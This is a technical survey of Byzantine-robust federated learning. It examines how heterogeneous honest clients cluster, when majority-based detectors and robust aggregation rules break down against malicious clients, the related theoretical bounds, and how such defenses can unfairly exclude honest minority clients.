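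In experiments reported in *Clustered Federated Learning* (Sattler, Müller and Samek, 2019), updates from several local steps separated groups of clients better than single gradients did. Methods that need clients to stay close together limit local training instead. In *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026), Dehghanpour, Noori and colleagues allow one pass per round and warn that averaging the clients' networks may work less well with longer local training.

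Quantity skew mainly changes the length of updates. With batches of 10, a client with 600 examples takes 60 steps per pass, and a client with 100 examples takes 10. If both have the same kind of data, the larger client sends a longer update in roughly the same direction. Clustering by Euclidean distance can separate the two clients, while cosine distance is mostly unaffected by the difference in length.

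Small datasets also make the direction of an update unreliable. Suppose a client draws ten images at random from four equally common classes and the model is still untrained. The bias gradient is zero on average, but chance class imbalances typically give it a length of 0.27 in a random direction. That is more than half the length of 0.5 for the clients in the four-class example, which lacked two classes. With 1,000 images instead of ten, the typical length falls to 0.027.

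### How training changes the gaps

Honest updates usually have a good deal in common, especially early on, when almost any data teach the model something useful. Think of each update as a common part of length *a* plus an individual part of length *d*. If the individual parts of two subgroups point in opposite directions, at right angles to the common part, the cosine between their updates is

$$\frac{a^2 - d^2}{a^2 + d^2}$$

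Even if the clients' data stay the same, the cosine between the two subgroups changes with the relative lengths of the common and individual parts. When the common part is ten times as long as the individual part, the cosine is 0.98 and the subgroups look like one cluster. The cosine falls to 0 when the two parts are equally long, and to −0.6 when the common part is half as long as the individual part.

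Training shrinks the common part, because the model settles where the average gradient is zero. Sattler and colleagues analyze this end point for clients drawn from two data distributions. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the fractions of the data from each distribution, and $\nabla R_1$ and $\nabla R_2$ are the two gradients, then

$$a_1 \nabla R_1 + a_2 \nabla R_2 = 0$$

If a single model fits everyone, both gradients are zero. Otherwise they point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, and the smaller group has the longer gradient. If that group holds 20% of the data, its gradient is four times as long as the other group's, so an honest minority stands out by length as well as direction.

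Clients with different data distributions can be told apart even when sampling noise is large. *Clustered Federated Learning* proves that, with two distributions and equal noise for every client, clients from the same distribution are more similar than clients from different ones as long as the noise is shorter than about 71% of the true gradient. In simulations with random vectors of 100 numbers, Sattler and colleagues could almost always find a correct split even when the noise was longer than the gradient, and with more than ten distributions.

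Label skew and feature skew don't always cause this kind of conflict. If the classes are easy to tell apart and the model is flexible enough, one model can serve all the clients, as in the logistic regression example. Their gradients then shrink toward zero, leaving mostly noise. Conflict persists when clients attach different labels to the same inputs, or when the model is too simple to fit all the data. Sattler and colleagues treat malicious clients as a special case of conflicting clients. They train a separate model for each group of clients, so they don't have to identify the honest groups, a step that outlier detection requires.

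### Separate groups or one diffuse cloud

Heterogeneous data produces separate clusters only if the clients fall into groups. *Discovering Collaboration from Novelty* (2026) defines one such case, clustered feature skew, in which all clients have the same class proportions and clients in the same group share a feature distribution.

In *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*, Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025) created four groups of 10 clients by rotating images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. They also used PACS, a dataset with pictures of the same seven classes from four sources. Of their 18 PACS clients, three held photographs, four art, four cartoons and seven sketches. Even if all 18 were honest, the largest group would make up only 39% of them.

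In other cases the clients vary continuously. Dirichlet sampling spreads the clients' expected gradients through the simplex that Bao and He describe. When alpha is large, the gradients lie close to the center and form one compact cluster. As alpha falls, they spread into a diffuse cloud, with some near the edges and no clear gaps between groups. When alpha is close to zero, most lie near the corners and form up to *M* clusters.

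Strong skew doesn't guarantee large groups either. In the pathological MNIST split described earlier, most clients hold two digits. If the model is untrained and each client has equal amounts of both digits, the bias gradients of two clients have a cosine of 1 if they hold the same pair, 0.375 if they share one digit and −0.25 if they share none. There are 45 possible pairs, so with 100 clients about two hold any given pair, and the clients partially overlap instead of forming a few clusters. A malicious client that relabels one of its digits as the other has a cosine of 0.67 with honest clients that hold the same pair, so it is closer to them than any honest client with a different pair is.

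Dehghanpour and colleagues had the same problem when they grouped 20 clients by their final-layer weights. In one setting, each client held a random 30 of the 100 classes in the image dataset CIFAR-100. The silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 when clients are about as close to a neighboring cluster as to their own, was 0.027. It rose only to 0.108 after they compressed the weights. The server never averages the clients' final layers, so differences between clients can build up over many rounds, and one would expect clearer groups than in ordinary updates. With Dirichlet sampling at an alpha of 0.3, giving each client a blend of several groups' models was slightly more accurate than assigning it to one group, which fits the idea that many clients lie between groups.

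Real datasets can combine these patterns. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026) finds label, quantity and feature skew together in FedISIC, a collection of skin images divided among six clients. A detector may then receive updates that form a few distinct groups, each with its own internal spread and with updates of different lengths.

### When honest clients do form one cluster

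The single-cluster assumption is reasonable when the differences between honest clients are small compared with what their updates share. That requires similar features across clients and label skew mild enough that the expected gradients stay near the center of the simplex.

Zhang, Williams and Toni give a bound for the second requirement. It uses the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into another. For the layers that follow the feature extractor, the bound is

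$$\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_j \rVert \le C \cdot W(\mu_i, \mu_j)$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ are the distributions of the two clients' features, *W* is the earth mover's distance between them, and *C* is a constant. Clients with nearly the same features thus send nearly the same gradients, provided that the same features call for the same label everywhere. The bound doesn't work in reverse, because clients with very different features can still happen to send similar gradients. Zhang, Williams and Toni also state the condition too weakly. They limit how fast the loss can change with the features, but the bound needs a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

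Large local datasets reduce noise in the updates, and datasets of similar size keep the updates at similar lengths. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that, with IID data, the size-weighted average of the updates matches, in expectation, an update computed on all the data together. For a single gradient step, each client's update then estimates the same gradient, and more data makes that estimate more precise. If the clients' distributions differ, more data makes each update a more precise estimate of that client's own gradient, which differs from the other clients' gradients.

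An operator can't tell from the model's accuracy whether skew is mild enough. In *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021) trained an undefended model on clothing images from ten clients, one of which planted a backdoor. When they increased the skew by lowering alpha from 1 to 0.25, ordinary accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 88.5%, but the backdoor's success rate rose from 64% to 77%. They didn't examine how the updates clustered.

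## When does an honest majority of clients stop being enough?

An honest majority doesn't guarantee a majority cluster. For example, 80% of clients can be honest while the largest honest cluster holds only 20% of all clients. The majority rule and the largest-cluster rule both depend on the size of individual clusters, so an honest majority spread over several clusters may satisfy neither.

### How large the honest cluster must be

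The conditions below are illustrative rather than proven results about any published detector. They assume that the detector cleanly separates the honest subgroups and that the malicious clients form one tight cluster of their own.

Let $\beta$ be the malicious share of all clients, and let *s* be the share of honest clients that belong to the largest honest subgroup. This subgroup makes up $s(1-\beta)$ of all clients, and the majority rule accepts it only if

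$$s(1-\beta) > \tfrac{1}{2}, \quad\text{which means}\quad s > \frac{1}{2(1-\beta)}$$

With 20% malicious clients, the largest subgroup must contain over 62.5% of the honest ones. With 40% malicious clients, it must contain over 83%.

A strict majority rule can't accept a purely malicious cluster while most clients are honest. If no cluster has a strict majority, the rule accepts no clients, whereas FLAME, according to its appendix, always selects some majority cluster.

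The largest-cluster rule always accepts someone, so it can fail in a worse way. If the honest clients form *m* subgroups of equal size, each subgroup makes up $(1-\beta)/m$ of all clients. The malicious cluster is the largest if

$$\beta > \frac{1-\beta}{m}, \quad\text{which means}\quad \beta > \frac{1}{m+1}$$

If honest clients split into equal clusters, malicious clients that send the same update form the largest cluster once their share of all clients exceeds 50% with one honest cluster, 33% with two, 20% with four and about 9% with ten. For example, 100 honest clients can fall into ten clusters of ten under the main-class bias scheme, and 11 malicious clients are then enough to form the largest cluster.

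For a given *m*, the threshold is lowest when the subgroups are equal in size. If the largest subgroup holds a share *s* of the honest clients, the threshold is $s/(1+s)$. Seven of the 18 PACS clients hold sketches, so the threshold is 28%, compared with 20% for four equal groups. An attacker would need eight malicious clients to outnumber those seven.

The largest-cluster rule tolerates more division among honest clients than the majority rule. With 20% malicious clients and two honest subgroups of 40% each, no cluster has a majority, but the largest cluster is still honest.

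### Sampling a few clients per round

These conditions can hold across the whole population but fail in some rounds, because the server usually collects updates from a random sample of clients. Suppose 20% of a very large population is malicious and the server samples ten clients per round. A majority of the sample, at least six clients, is malicious in 0.64% of rounds. Over 1,000 rounds, this should happen about six times, and the chance that it happens at least once is 99.8%.

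Failure is more likely when the honest clients are divided. If they form two equal subgroups, each subgroup is twice as large as the malicious group in the population, but the malicious clients still form the largest cluster in 5.9% of the samples of ten clients. This is about nine times as often as they form a majority.

The majority rule does even worse. Suppose one subgroup contains 70% of the honest clients and 56% of all clients, a majority of the population. If each round samples ten clients, fewer than six come from this subgroup in 47% of rounds, so it lacks a majority. With 100 clients per round, it lacks a majority in about 13% of rounds.

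Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, analyze this problem for federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. They begin with the extreme case of one client per round, in which training can succeed only if the server never picks a malicious client. With 1% malicious clients and 1,000 rounds, the chance of that is 0.004%. For larger samples, they prove that the malicious share of the sample stays at or below a tolerated level $\hat\beta$ in all *T* rounds, with probability at least *p*, if the sample size *r* satisfies

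$$r \ge \frac{\ln\!\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat\beta, \beta)}, \qquad D(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

or if the server samples everyone. The function *D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how unusual a sample with share *a* is when the population has share *b*. For 1,000 rounds, 99% certainty and 20% malicious clients, 55 clients per round are enough to keep the malicious clients below half. With 40% malicious clients, the requirement rises to about 575.

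These sample sizes keep honest clients in the majority, but they don't ensure that any one cluster contains a majority. The same formula works for any fixed set of clients, including those outside the subgroup that makes up 56% of the population. Keeping those clients below half of the sample in all 1,000 rounds takes about 1,600 clients per round instead of 55.

### Measuring how much honest gradients differ

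The counting conditions apply to particular rules, but Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) ask in *Robust Distributed Learning* at what share of malicious clients every possible algorithm fails. That share depends on how much the honest clients differ, so the analysis requires a measure of gradient dissimilarity.

Let *n* be the number of clients, *f* the number of malicious ones and *H* the set of honest ones. Write $L_k$ for the loss of client *k*, which is the model's error on that client's data, and $L_H$ for the average loss of the honest clients. The honest clients satisfy (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every possible model *w*,

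$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{k\in H}\lVert\nabla L_k(w)-\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2$$

The left side is the spread of the honest gradients, measured as their average squared distance from their mean. *G* limits the spread at the best shared model, where the mean gradient is zero. *B* allows the spread to grow as the mean gradient gets longer.

Earlier theory mostly used *G* alone, which excludes even simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues give an example with two honest clients and one parameter *w*. One client has the loss $w^2/2$, and the other's loss doesn't depend on *w*. Their gradients are *w* and 0, so the spread is $w^2/4$, which exceeds any fixed $G^2$ once *w* is large enough. But the square of the mean gradient, $w/2$, is also $w^2/4$, so the condition holds with *G* = 0 and *B* = 1.

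### The breakdown point

The breakdown point is the malicious share at which no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error. Under (*G*, *B*)-gradient dissimilarity, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that a guarantee is possible only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

Below this point, some error can still be unavoidable. If $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which an algorithm's guaranteed loss exceeds the lowest possible average honest loss, then

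$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2$$

Here $\mu$ is a lower bound on the curvature of the average honest loss. The theorem covers bowl-shaped losses with a single lowest point. The table lists the breakdown point and the middle factor of the error bound for several values of $B^2$.

| $B^2$ | Breakdown point | Error factor with 10% malicious | Error factor with 20% malicious |
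|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | Unbounded |
| 8 | 10% | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The usual limit of one half on the malicious share applies only when *B* is zero. With $B^2 = 2$, the limit falls to 25%. The error bound grows quickly near that limit, increasing sixfold as the malicious share rises from 20% to 24%.

A small *G* reduces the unavoidable error. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that training can reach the exact optimum despite malicious clients if heterogeneity is mild or the model is flexible enough to fit all the honest data. But the formula for the breakdown point doesn't include *G*, so even a model that fits every honest client's data perfectly gives no protection beyond that point.

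The formula agrees with the counting condition in one simple case. Suppose *m* equal honest subgroups have gradients of the same length *g*, all at right angles to one another. The mean gradient has squared length $g^2/m$, and the spread is $g^2(1-1/m)$. With *G* = 0, this requires $B^2 = m-1$, which puts the breakdown point at $1/(m+1)$, the same threshold as for the largest-cluster rule. At that share, the malicious group is the same size as each honest subgroup, so size can't be used to identify it. This match holds for gradients at a single model, but *B* has to cover every model and may need to be larger.

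### Two honest groups, one set of messages

An example with ten clients, at most three of them malicious, shows why no algorithm can do better. The model has one parameter. Three clients send gradients that pull it toward 0, and three pull it toward 10 just as strongly. The parameter doesn't affect the loss on the other four clients' data, so their gradients are zero.

If the three clients that pull toward 0 are malicious, the best model is 10, which suits all seven honest clients perfectly. If the three that pull toward 10 are malicious instead, the best model is 0, which also suits all seven honest clients perfectly. The server receives the same messages in every round in both cases, so any algorithm must treat them alike, even though 70% of the clients are honest. The midpoint, 5, is wrong by 5 in either case. If the upper target were 1,000 instead of 10, the midpoint would be wrong by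 500.

Clustering doesn't resolve the tie. The groups have three, four and three members, so none has a majority, and the largest group's updates leave the parameter unchanged. Comparing each client with its own past updates, as *FLDetector* does, doesn't help either, because the malicious clients behave exactly as honest clients with different data would.

The example also shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the honest clients are the four with zero gradients and three with a gradient of length *g*. Their mean gradient has length $3g/7$, and the spread is $12g^2/49$. The spread is 4/3 times the squared length of the mean, so $B^2 = 4/3$. This gives a breakdown point of $1/(2+4/3)$, or 30%, the malicious share in the example. For *n* clients, *f* of them malicious, the same calculation gives $B^2 = (n-2f)/f$, which rearranges to $f/n = 1/(2+B^2)$.

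The proof in *Robust Distributed Learning* uses the same three groups but gives the middle group a flatter loss, with its minimum at 0. If that loss is a tenth as steep as the others', the best models in the two cases are 0 and 8.8, so an algorithm that can't tell the cases apart must miss one of them by at least 4.4. *B* limits how flat the middle group's loss can be relative to the others', and *G* limits how far apart the targets can be. At or above the breakdown point, the middle group's loss can be arbitrarily flat, so the targets can be arbitrarily far apart. Below that point, the flatness is limited, so the lower bound on the error is finite.

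### What the limit leaves out

The theorem proves that every algorithm fails on some set of losses, but a particular group of hospitals or phones may not have such losses. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues also trained a least-squares model with seven honest clients, each holding a single data point, and three malicious ones. Training succeeded against four kinds of attack despite the extreme heterogeneity.

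In another experiment, ten honest clients each held MNIST images of a single digit, and between one and nine malicious clients flipped the signs of their gradients. Four robust aggregation rules, each combined with a step that mixes similar updates before filtering, failed to converge once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious. With ten honest clients, it takes four malicious ones to exceed that share (4 of 14, or 29%).

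For $B^2 = 2$, the breakdown point is a quarter. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues present the theorem as the first formal explanation of the result. The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at most, because they could only estimate *G* and *B* with a heuristic, and the failure of four rules against one attack doesn't show that every algorithm would fail.

An operator can't easily work out *B* in advance, because it depends on the honest clients' losses at every possible model. For convex losses, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues prove that $B^2 = 2L_{\max}/\mu - 1$ is large enough, where $L_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of any honest client's loss. If $L_{\max}$ is ten times $\mu$, this gives $B^2 = 19$ and a breakdown point below 5%. But a much smaller *B* may also satisfy the condition, in which case the breakdown point would be much higher.

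The theorem also measures success by the average loss across honest clients. If the loss rises by one point for 5% of honest clients, the average rises by only 0.05 points. An algorithm can therefore meet the theorem's standard and still give a minority of honest clients a poor model.

A clustering detector can fail far below the breakdown point, even with no malicious clients. Karimireddy and colleagues describe clients that each hold either +1 or −1, in nearly equal numbers. With 51 clients at −1 and 50 at +1, the average is about −0.01, but a majority rule accepts the 51 and returns −1. If each client's loss is half the squared distance from its own number, the spread is almost exactly 1 at every model, so *G* is about 1 and *B* is 0. The breakdown point is then 50%, and the unavoidable error with no malicious clients is zero, so all of the error comes from the majority rule.

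Karimireddy and colleagues built this example to criticize Krum, which picks a single update that lies close to many others, and two kinds of median. They also tested these rules on MNIST with 20 honest clients, unequal class sizes and non-IID data. Plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy, while the three rules reached 80% to 90%, which corresponds to learning only the two or three most common digits.

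### Newer bounds

Work from 2025 and 2026 has refined the error bounds without changing the limit of $1/(2+B^2)$. Much of it uses a robustness coefficient, $\kappa$, to describe how well an aggregation rule estimates the average of the honest updates. The rule's squared error must be at most $\kappa$ times the spread of those updates, whichever *n* − *f* clients are honest. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is 0.33 when 20% of clients are malicious.

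Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues had already shown that gradient descent with such a rule eventually reaches an error of order

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

provided that $\kappa B^2 < 1$. With the lowest possible $\kappa$, this matches their lower bound and their breakdown point. They knew of no rule that achieves this value.

The known guarantees are much weaker than the impossibility theorem allows. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) lists coefficients for common aggregation rules. With 20% malicious clients, the coefficient is 7.1 for the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. The guarantee then requires $B^2$ to be below 0.14, although the impossibility theorem only excludes values of 3 or more. Gaucher and colleagues also propose a better rule and prove that its error is within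 a constant factor of the optimum up to a malicious share of $1/(2(1+3B^2))$. With $B^2 = 2$, that share is 7%, far below the theorem's limit of 25%. A client population with a malicious share between 7% and 25% may be safe, but their result doesn't guarantee near-optimal error.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) extends the two-scenario argument to aggregation rules. It constructs two problems with different best models and a robust rule that returns the same result for both, so the server's model follows the same path in each. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026), the resulting error is of order $\kappa G^2$ when *B* = 0. The 2026 paper extends the bound to nonzero *B*, proving that an error of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ can be unavoidable.

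Ruan and colleagues' bound is larger than the 2023 bound whenever $\kappa$ is well above $f/(n-2f)$, but they go too far in calling it strictly stronger. The 2023 bound applies to every algorithm, while theirs applies to an aggregation rule that they designed to make the largest error its coefficient allows. They show that an analysis based on $\kappa$ alone can't guarantee less error, but the geometric median or any other real rule may still make less error than its coefficient allows.

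Ruan and colleagues also separate heterogeneity from random noise. A client that computes its gradient on a few examples at a time adds noise, which it can reduce by sending momentum, a running average of its recent gradients. They prove that momentum removes the lasting error caused by noise but not the error caused by heterogeneity. In their MNIST experiments with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, momentum improved accuracy under every attack, but the models still fell short of one trained on the honest clients alone. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues find a similar limit for local training, where extra local steps average out noise but do not remove the heterogeneity term.

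All these bounds assume that the server trains one model for all clients and has no trusted data. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) drops the first assumption by giving each client its own final layer, which removes the lasting error from heterogeneity under the paper's conditions.

### Returning several answers instead of one

When the server can't tell which of several groups is honest, it can return one answer per plausible group. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies this approach, called list-decodable learning, for data in which the honest part may be a minority. A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most a fixed number of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate to within a stated error.

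If half of the data are real and the fake half has the same distribution except for a distant mean, no algorithm can tell which mean is right. But a list of both means contains the right one. In the ten-client example, the list would contain 0 and 10.

The approach works with far fewer honest data points because fake data that resemble the real data can shift the answer only slightly, while fake data that differ a lot form their own cluster and add another entry to the list. If *h* is the honest share and $\sigma$ limits the spread of the honest data in any direction, Charikar and colleagues can estimate the mean with an error of about $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$ when *h* is at most one half, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The error is about $2\sigma$ at *h* = 25% and about $5\sigma$ at 4%. The length of the list depends on $1/h$, not on the amount of data.

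This suits honest subgroups better than a majority rule does. If each client's update counts as one data point, one can treat a single subgroup as the real data and everything else, including the other honest clients, as untrusted. Suppose four honest subgroups and a malicious cluster each hold 20% of the clients. Treating all the honest clients as one group gives *h* = 80%, but $\sigma$ then includes the gaps between subgroups. If only one subgroup is treated as the real data, *h* falls to 20% and $\sigma$ covers only the differences within that subgroup. Charikar and colleagues show that their method can recover such groups, even with malicious data present, if the group means are further apart than roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{h}$.

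The server still has to choose from the list. Charikar and colleagues propose using a small set of verified data to do this, and expect the number of examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. But the choice can't be more accurate than the best entry on the list. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, which limited the methods that use trusted data to pick from them. When clients are heterogeneous, verified records from one hospital also favor the answer that fits that hospital, so the server could reject honest hospitals with different patients.

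## Which honest clients are excluded, and what does the model lose?

A detector that removes clients in every round removes honest ones when nobody attacks. k-means with *k* = 2 always returns two groups, so a server that discards the smaller group without testing the gap between them can lose almost half of its honest clients in a round with no attackers.

Which honest clients the filter excludes depends on how their updates are grouped. If all clients have similar data and their updates differ mainly through sampling noise, a client can be excluded in one round and kept in the next. This makes training noisier, but no kind of data is lost. If 70 clients have one kind of data and 30 have another, the filter tends to separate the two subgroups every round, so the server keeps excluding the same 30 clients and the model loses their kind of data.

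Let *e* be the share of honest clients that the server excludes. Write $\bar\Delta_{\text{in}}$ for the average update of the clients it keeps, $\bar\Delta_{\text{out}}$ for the average of those it excludes, and $\bar\Delta$ for the average over everyone. Then

$$\bar\Delta_{\text{in}} - \bar\Delta = e\,(\bar\Delta_{\text{in}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{out}})$$

The error from excluding honest clients changes direction from round to round and largely cancels out if the exclusions are random. If the server keeps excluding the same subgroup, the error consistently pushes the model toward fitting the remaining clients, and more rounds of training don't correct it.

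### The cost of preparing for an attack

A server can ignore honest clients even without splitting them into groups. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ from the previous section limits an aggregation rule's squared error to $\kappa$ times the spread of the honest updates, whichever clients are honest. Suppose a server prepares for 20 malicious clients out of 100, but all 100 are honest. If 80 of them send identical updates, the limit must also hold for the case where only those 80 are honest. Their spread is zero, so the rule must return exactly their update, and the other 20 clients have no influence.

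*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the damage. If the server prepares for $\hat f$ malicious clients out of *n* and there are none, the excess loss can be at least

$$\frac{\hat f\,G^2}{2\mu\,(n-\hat f)}$$

where *G* measures how much honest gradients differ and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature, as before. Preparing for 20 malicious clients out of 100 gives $0.125\,G^2/\mu$, and preparing for 40 gives $0.33\,G^2/\mu$. When all clients have the same data, *G* is zero and the bound disappears.

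*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar harm in experiments. Each client multiplies its update by its own loss, so clients for whom the model performs badly count for more. The server scores the updates using a small trusted dataset and rejects a fixed number of them. With ten honest clients and no attacker, a server set to reject four updates necessarily had a false positive rate of 40%.

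This had little effect on overall accuracy, which fell from 82.25% to 79.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.83% to 93.78% on MNIST, and rose slightly on a set of handwritten characters. The label skew was moderate, with a Dirichlet parameter of 1, so the accepted clients' data probably covered most of what was in the rejected clients' data. But the fifth of clients with the highest losses kept only 53% to 79% of the weight that the method was supposed to give them.

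Sun and colleagues also tried a threshold that adapts to the spread of the scores. It reduced the false positive rate in clean rounds to between 2.8% and 5.7%, but in attacked rounds it caught 71% to 79% of malicious updates, compared with 88% to 97% for the fixed number.

### Losing the rarer classes

When clients hold different classes, excluding some clients can remove whole classes from the model. This happened in the attack-free MNIST test by Karimireddy and colleagues, described in the previous section. They made each digit rarer than the one before, sorted the images by digit and divided them in order among the 20 honest clients. The table compares plain averaging with four robust rules.

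| Rule | Accuracy with IID data | Accuracy with non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.79% | 98.75% |
| Krum | 97.95% | 89.90% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72% | 80.36% |
| Geometric median | 98.62% | 82.60% |
| Centered clipping | 98.78% | 98.78% |

Like clustering detectors, these rules assume that honest updates lie around one center, so that the most central update can represent them all, though they don't flag anyone. This assumption fails in the earlier example of 51 clients at −1 and 50 at +1. Krum adds up the squared distances from each update to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbors, where *f* is the number of malicious clients it prepares for, and keeps only the update with the smallest total. With *f* = 0, it counts 99 neighbors for each client. A client at −1 has 50 neighbors at distance zero and 49 at distance 2, for a total of 49 × 2² = 196. A client at +1 has 49 at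 distance zero and 50 at distance 2, for a total of 50 × 2² = 200. Krum therefore returns −1, although the average is close to zero.

Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that models trained with the three failing rules learned only the two or three most common digits. If that is right, the test images must have been as unequal as the training images, because such models would score at most about 30% on a test set with ten equal classes. If each digit were 45% as common as the one ranked above it, for example, the two most common would make up 80% of the images and the three most common 91%. A model can therefore reach 90% accuracy while failing on seven of the ten digits.

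Centered clipping kept its accuracy because it lets every client have some influence instead of looking for a representative one. It starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each client can move the result from that guess. Bucketing, which first averages the updates in small random groups, also recovered much of the accuracy that the other rules had lost.

Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu measured this kind of loss more directly, as the difference in accuracy between the best and the worst class. Their defense compares the signs of the clients' updates for each parameter. Where too few clients agree, it moves the parameter the opposite way. This isn't a clustering rule either, but it does penalize honest disagreement. With ten clients, one of them planting a backdoor, the gap changed as follows:

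| Dataset and Dirichlet parameter | Gap without the defense | Gap with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 29.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 33.9 points | 51.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 35.2 points | 45.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 56.5 points | 90.3 points |

A gap of 90.3 points means accuracy on the worst class was below 10%. Overall accuracy in that setting fell from 71.8% to 57.1%, so an operator would have noticed a problem. On Fashion-MNIST with the same skew, the gap grew by almost 18 points while overall accuracy fell by only about four.

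### Atypical clients aren't always small

*Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) tested whether the clients with the least data suffer most, using real medical data. Medical collaborations typically involve three to six hospitals, so wrongly excluding one removes between a sixth and a third of all clients. The study compared eight aggregation rules over 54,214 training runs. It paired each attacked run with one that left the attacker out, to separate the harm done by the attack from the loss of that hospital's honest data.

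Robust rules that ignore dataset size consistently reduced the influence of whichever hospital sent the most atypical updates. This was the smallest hospital in the heart-disease records, a Swiss one with 6% of the data, but a larger one in TCGA, a cancer dataset, and in the ISIC skin images. For median-type rules and centered clipping, the correlation between a hospital's size and its influence ranged from −0.35 to −0.77. So centered clipping, which lost nothing on the unequal digits, can still reduce a large hospital's influence.

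Giving larger hospitals more weight isn't a safe correction, because the attacker may control one of them. On ISIC, rules that depend on these weights lost 16.1 to 25.1 percentage points to the attacks themselves.

Honest clients with high losses are also at risk of exclusion, because their updates tend to be long. Sun and colleagues counted how many honest updates in the highest-loss fifth each detector rejected, across seven attacks on four datasets. H-nobs, which filters updates by length, rejected 22% to 36% of them on average and up to 92% under the worst attack. Clients in this setting deliberately lengthen their updates when their loss is high, so a length filter is bound to do badly. The effect should be weaker in ordinary federated averaging.

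FUSE checks whether an update is a plausible mixture of class gradients, and it rejected between 0% and 9.7% of the same group. The 9.7% figure is for AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, and is due entirely to one attack, which hides malicious updates within the normal spread of honest ones. Under that attack, FUSE rejected none of the malicious updates. Because it had to reject four updates per round, all four came from honest clients, and it rejected 68% of the highest-loss fifth. A detector that must reject a fixed number of updates can therefore miss attackers and exclude honest clients at the same time.

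### Counting rejected minority clients

Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair Detection of Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, counted how often detectors reject clients whose data come from a demographic minority. They used three tables of personal records:

| Dataset | Task | Minority | Majority, minority and malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Predict an income above $50,000 | Black people | 30, 19 and 1 |
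| Athletes | Predict whether a male Olympic athlete is at least 175 cm tall | Athletes from South and Southeast Asia | 60, 29 and 1 |
| Bank Marketing | Predict whether a bank customer takes out a term deposit | Divorced people | 30, 19 and 1 |

Each client held 1,500 records, 100 of them for testing. The malicious client flipped labels. On Adult, 55% of its records were of Black people with high incomes, and the other 45% were of Black people with low incomes, whom it relabeled as high earners.

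The baseline detector computes the average update and measures each client's Euclidean distance from it. If $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the first and third quartiles of these distances, it accepts a client only if the distance *d* satisfies

$$Q_1 - 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1) \;\le\; d \;\le\; Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

Singh and colleagues proposed three replacements. In the first, minority clients publish attributes such as sex or ethnicity under a pseudonym. The server then uses microaggregation to put clients with similar attributes into groups of between *k* and 2*k* − 1, and applies the distance rule within each group. The second fits a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to the updates and rejects any update that is very improbable under the mixture. The third runs DBSCAN and rejects only the updates it labels as noise, so it accepts every cluster.

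All three replacements wrongly flagged fewer minority updates. The table gives the totals over 100 rounds, with the percentage of all minority updates in parentheses, assuming that every client took part in every round.

| Detector | Adult | Athletes | Bank Marketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the average | 183 (9.6%) | 385 (13.3%) | 271 (14.3%) |
| Declared attributes | 102 (5.4%) | 213 (7.3%) | 158 (8.3%) |
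| Gaussian mixture | 131 (6.9%) | 227 (7.8%) | 172 (9.1%) |
| DBSCAN | 126 (6.6%) | 234 (8.1%) | 164 (8.6%) |

Accuracy for minority clients also rose. With two local training steps and the best settings for each replacement, it increased from 91.3% to 95.8–97.8% on Adult, from 94.0% to 95.9–96.9% on Athletes, and from 91.6% to 95.5–97.4% on Bank Marketing. With poor settings, accuracy could fall below the baseline. On Athletes, DBSCAN with its widest radius and five local steps reached 89.5%, compared with 92.8% for the baseline.

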